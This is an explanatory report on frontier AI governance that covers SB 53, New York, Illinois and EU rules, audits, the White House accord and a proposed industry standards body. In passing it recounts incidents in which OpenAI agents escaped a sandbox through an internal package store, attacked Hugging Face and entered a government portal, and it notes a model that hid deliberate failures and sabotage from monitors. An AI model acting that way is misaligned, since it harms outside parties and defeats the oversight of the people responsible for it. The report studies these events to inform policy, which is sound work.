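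No complex industry can literally guarantee safety, and SUBSAFE is no guarantee that a submarine will never sink. But Heelan is right about who should bear the burden of proof. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and gained nothing from it. A company's managers, who stand to benefit from the model, may accept a risk that the people whose computers it attacks would not.

Safety cases also help only if managers have agreed what would count as success. The Alignment Forum post *openai has already ended an internal pause* argues that developers have set many conditions for taking action but almost none for resuming work. It reports a search of company policies, safety-case research and the European Union's code of practice, which found mostly promises to reduce risk to an "acceptable level". The main exception was a set of numbered security levels for protecting model weights.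 The search was done with Claude's help and may have missed something, but OpenAI's restart supports the argument. OpenAI reported what its agents had found before training resumed on 1 October, but did not report any standard, set in advance, that the results had to meet.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI redeployed another internal model after a pause. The company had changed the model's training because the model remembered instructions less reliably during long tasks, and had based new tests on the incidents it had seen. If a monitor paused a session, the user, who understood the task best but also most wanted it finished, could review what had happened and decide whether to let the model continue.

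David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve frontier launches, resigned because he thought OpenAI's culture had not caught up with the danger. The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that he criticised the company for releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerged. He wants AI companies to bring in safety experts from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training and withholds models when it needs to slow down. It did both in 2026, though each training pause followed an escape that its earlier safeguards had not prevented.

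OpenAI has since proposed setting conditions before another problem occurs. By the start of December, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted developers to agree on limits to their models' capabilities and to prove that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. For the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. This is closer to a stop rule than the September guidelines are, because a developer would have to produce the evidence before training a more capable model.

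The difficulty is measuring capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words or parts of words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures meaning better prediction. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking during reinforcement learning without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone.

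## Laws, outside auditors and a proposed industry standards body

OpenAI chose most of its new training procedures itself and could legally drop many of them. But California and the European Union already require large developers to write and follow a safety policy. New York will require the same from January 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly outside audit in 2028. The US federal government still relies on voluntary promises.

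### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. The legislature turned their recommendations into a second bill, SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as "much narrower" than the first. Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he called it a blueprint for other states while the country had no comprehensive federal law.

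The statute, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Later training counts towards the total, so a developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ calculations in pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning is covered, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers.

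A large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The framework has to explain the company's capability thresholds and safeguards, how it uses outside testers, how it protects model weights and how it handles the risks of internal use.

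Under SB 53, the state requires a developer to follow its own framework and can fine it for failing to do so. The state doesn't set the thresholds or decide which safeguards are good enough. Before the law, a developer that ignored its published policy mainly risked embarrassment.

The drawback is that a company has a reason to promise less, because the attorney general can fine it for breaking a commitment and vague commitments are hard to break. The company can also withdraw a pledge to pause by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

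A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to warn a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury from a loss of control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

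The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so California's law would have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the fourth definition. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal exceeded its authority, but the public accounts do not describe it as deceiving OpenAI, so the law may not have required a report of that incident.

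Incident reports are also confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary once a year from 2027. It can pass reports to other agencies but has no duty to warn other developers or testers. A warning would have had to come within hours to help the British testers, whose agents began misbehaving a day after Anthropic identified similar attacks by the same model.

SB 53 does more to address internal use, which rules tied to release do not cover. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. This includes the risk that a model will get around human oversight. Officials cannot require a more thorough assessment.

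The law also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

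The law requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns and to share those reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Regular reports could make directors less dependent on one person's suspicion. Helen Toner, for example, discovered the missing approvals at OpenAI only because she asked for the paperwork. But the law does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so it is unclear how much it would help an employee who spoke candidly to a visiting researcher.

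Only the attorney general can bring a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that could face it.

### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European Union's code of practice.

The new document covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework because it uses California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, two dangers that the European code lists but the Preparedness Framework does not track with thresholds.

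OpenAI now has three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second if it performs about as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. Astra came at least partway to meeting the second condition, since it could hide deliberate failures and some sabotage when testers told it to. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, and its tier for manipulation is still mostly a plan for further research. But the laws made OpenAI define tiers for loss of control, which it had previously left in a research category.

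Decisions about safety changed less. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but gives no figure for those levels. It says only that it "may" ask outside experts for advice. OpenAI does specify which legal entity is responsible. In Europe it is OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk, and in California it is the main operating company.

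OpenAI applies the framework's risk process to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases" to internal models that might evade oversight. The company never intended to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so whether the process covered that model depends on what "some cases" means.

A published policy can create a legal risk. OpenAI writes that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in closed environments with limited outgoing connections. That same month, its agents reached the internet through the internal package store. California's attorney general would have to decide whether this gap in the sandbox broke that promise. The law allows false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but that defence would be harder to use after staff had noticed the forbidden connections.

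### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar plan. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act applies only to models with more than $100 million in computing costs and to risks of at least 100 casualties. By contrast, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same core template, and refers to New York's law as amended. The $100 million and 100-casualty thresholds may come from the version before the amendments. New York requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

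Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline and, from 2028, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier AI safety each year. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied with the law, explains every deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must send the report to the state and publish a redacted version. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

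The Illinois audit checks compliance with the law and the company's internal controls. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a test its framework required, but may have no grounds to object that the framework sets its thresholds too high. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a thorough audit cost as much as the consultants' fees for the Nimrod's second safety case, more than £3 million, it would be cheaper to pay the fine for a first violation.

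AI companies supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). Their support may mean that they took auditing seriously, expected these audits to be bearable, or both.

The EU's AI Act has the strongest penalties. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's limit, poses that risk. Developers can show they comply by following the Code of Practice, which requires a safety framework and a report on each model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model, demand changes, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market.

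| Arrangement | What the developer must write | Who checks | Who can stop work | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | A framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of internal-use risks | State officials, mainly from what the company sends them | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | State officials | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
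| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | A framework and a report on each new model | An auditor hired by the developer, and state officials | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code, enforceable since August 2026 | A framework and a report on each model | The European Commission | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
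| White House accord, September 2026 | Minimum standards for internal controls | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The developer | No set penalty |

For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. But the European Commission's power over the market would be of little use against a prototype in an American data centre that nobody plans to sell. None of these arrangements clearly gives an outside official the power to halt a dangerous RL run, the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

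### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes a much wider inspection than the one Illinois requires. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area they would check a company's claims, then judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine hardware and management as well as models, because testing a model by itself may not reveal an unsafe decision about it.

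Suppose an auditor had arrived at OpenAI in June 2026 to check the claim that models ran in closed environments. A basic review might have compared the company's written description with some test results. With deeper access, the auditor could have inspected the network settings, read the record of alerts and interviewed on-call staff, who could have described how agents had used the package store to reach the internet in May. The auditor would then have had to find out whether anyone had closed that route, and who could stop a test if another route appeared.

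Auditors would also see how the company had allocated its computing power, which would help them find work it had left out of its reports. For example, if its declared training runs accounted for only 80 per cent of the capacity set aside for training, auditors could ask how the company had used the other 20 per cent.

In the paper, Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. At Level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation more broadly. The co-authors want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. At Level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They concede that nobody can yet do audits at Level 3 or 4.

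Even a good audit can go out of date quickly. If an auditor had approved OpenAI's network in early September, a mistake in the settings could still have let a model out on the 20th. The paper therefore recommends that each finding state the conditions it depends on and expire when they change. Auditors would do periodic in-depth reviews, monitor fast-changing parts automatically, and return after a major release or serious incident. Illinois requires one audit a year, but a developer may release several models in that time.

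The developer usually pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to avoid offending it. Brundage and his colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts, and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that might carry out audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, but they are also well placed to know what companies currently keep from outsiders.

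### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and says the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

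The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Commitment | Target date |
|---|---|
| Controls that check whether models are aligned and stay out of systems they should not enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
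| An external auditor to monitor model safety | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee to review compliance | Meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first commitment addresses what went wrong in the summer. The board committee could also help, provided it reads the auditor's report without executives editing it first. Peach Bottom's directors had to act partly because INPO's criticism reached them directly.

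Companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. Unless the companies and auditors agree on common standards, six auditors could check six different things and all give their approval. The White House's list of dates also does not mention publishing the auditors' findings or what would happen after a bad report.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework a positive step in many ways and a path towards self-regulation, although it leaves some questions open. This fairly describes its potential. Company executives signed it in public beside the president, so ignoring it could embarrass them, but they may also find it easy to satisfy.

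### The proposed Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an independent body to test frontier models before release. Industry would pay for it, but independent technical experts would make up most of its board. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* explains that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test their ability to hack, help make biological weapons and deceive people. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

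Hassabis based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. FINRA draws on the industry's knowledge, and it can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without federal supervision, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the companies had wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies' own body would set standards for testing models,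 reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody had explained how it would enforce them.

The companies hoped to launch the standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but no news of a launch had appeared by early December. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August. He remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

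The proposed Standards Authority could still give the auditors hired under the White House accord a shared standard and tell every developer about a near miss within a day or two. INPO did similar work, but insurers and a federal regulator could act on its findings. The Standards Authority would need similar backing, such as customers or insurers who refuse to deal with companies that fail its tests.

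### Common standards or a cartel

The developers' best argument for common rules is that, without them, a company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that does not. If every company has to pass the same test, none is at a disadvantage for doing it properly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted companies to coordinate "and make sure we have enough time to do this safely", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

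Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies setting them. Consistent with that position, Cohere later signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, along with Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and six other companies. The call includes promises to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when they go wrong.

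Companies have used standards bodies to harm competitors. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after representatives of a leading manufacturer, who served on one of its committees, used its boiler safety code to suggest that a rival's device was unsafe. The false warning carried weight because the code served a real purpose in preventing deadly boiler explosions. An AI standards body could do similar damage if it designed a test around its founders' methods or made testing so expensive that only they could afford it. Hassabis proposed exempting start-ups and academic systems, but a small company would lose that exemption as soon as it built a frontier model.

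Antitrust officials can also object to an agreement that its members sincerely believe protects safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the case of engineers who had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because antitrust laws do not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

A shared method of testing whether models can hack is fairly easy to defend under antitrust law, because each company can still build and sell what it likes. An agreement to wait three months before the next training run might do more for safety, but it is much riskier legally because it limits what the companies produce. A company can ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan. Officials would also have less to object to if the standards were open to all developers and the standards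 body's board had an independent majority.

Federal supervision would also help protect the Standards Authority from antitrust suits. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange keep fixed commission rates, which would normally break antitrust law, because Congress had given a federal agency authority over them. Without government oversight, the Standards Authority would not have that protection and could be sued if it tried to slow its members down.

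### How far the rules should bind

The Trump administration prefers voluntary, industry-led measures and, Levi and colleagues report, strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. Models change in weeks, so a fixed rule can become outdated. NIH had a similar worry in 1976, when it decided against asking Congress for a law on recombinant DNA. Companies also complain about following different rules in different states. Shen and Lim report in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that Anthropic supported SB 53 early on but would have preferred a consistent national approach.

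The three states have written similar laws, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own. Congress could therefore end most of the inconsistency by passing a law. *United States*, Tam's late-November survey of frontier AI rules, describes bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by then.

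Federal practice has also been informal. TechCentral writes that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, about a month before Hassabis made his proposal, showed that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the government was keeping a new voluntary framework for frontier models unpublished, which annoyed smaller developers. Companies that have not read the framework cannot prepare for it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it consistently.

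Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standard-setting and auditing, and opposes a regulator controlled by the White House. A president could use such an agency to help friendly companies or punish critical ones. But without a regulator, an independent auditor cannot make a company act on its findings, so this option also needs a law that sets consequences for a bad audit.

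Senator Bernie Sanders rejects voluntary industry standards and wants "binding international safety rules". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Of the American proposals, Amodei's would do the most to move the final decision about a release away from people who profit from it. But to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, the agency would also need some authority over training and testing.

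OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons expertise that no private company can match. This is a good reason for the government to help test the most dangerous abilities, and a reason to doubt that an industry body could do the work alone.

A national law would still not reach most developers abroad. Hassabis wants the same tests for every frontier model sold in the United States, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six national governments and ten companies had signed the Paris call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta had not, and nobody had said how its promises would be enforced. In December the British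 prime minister, Andy Burnham, was preparing to propose a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI. Its members could set conditions for selling models in their own markets, as the EU does, but would need US or Chinese cooperation to inspect most frontier training.
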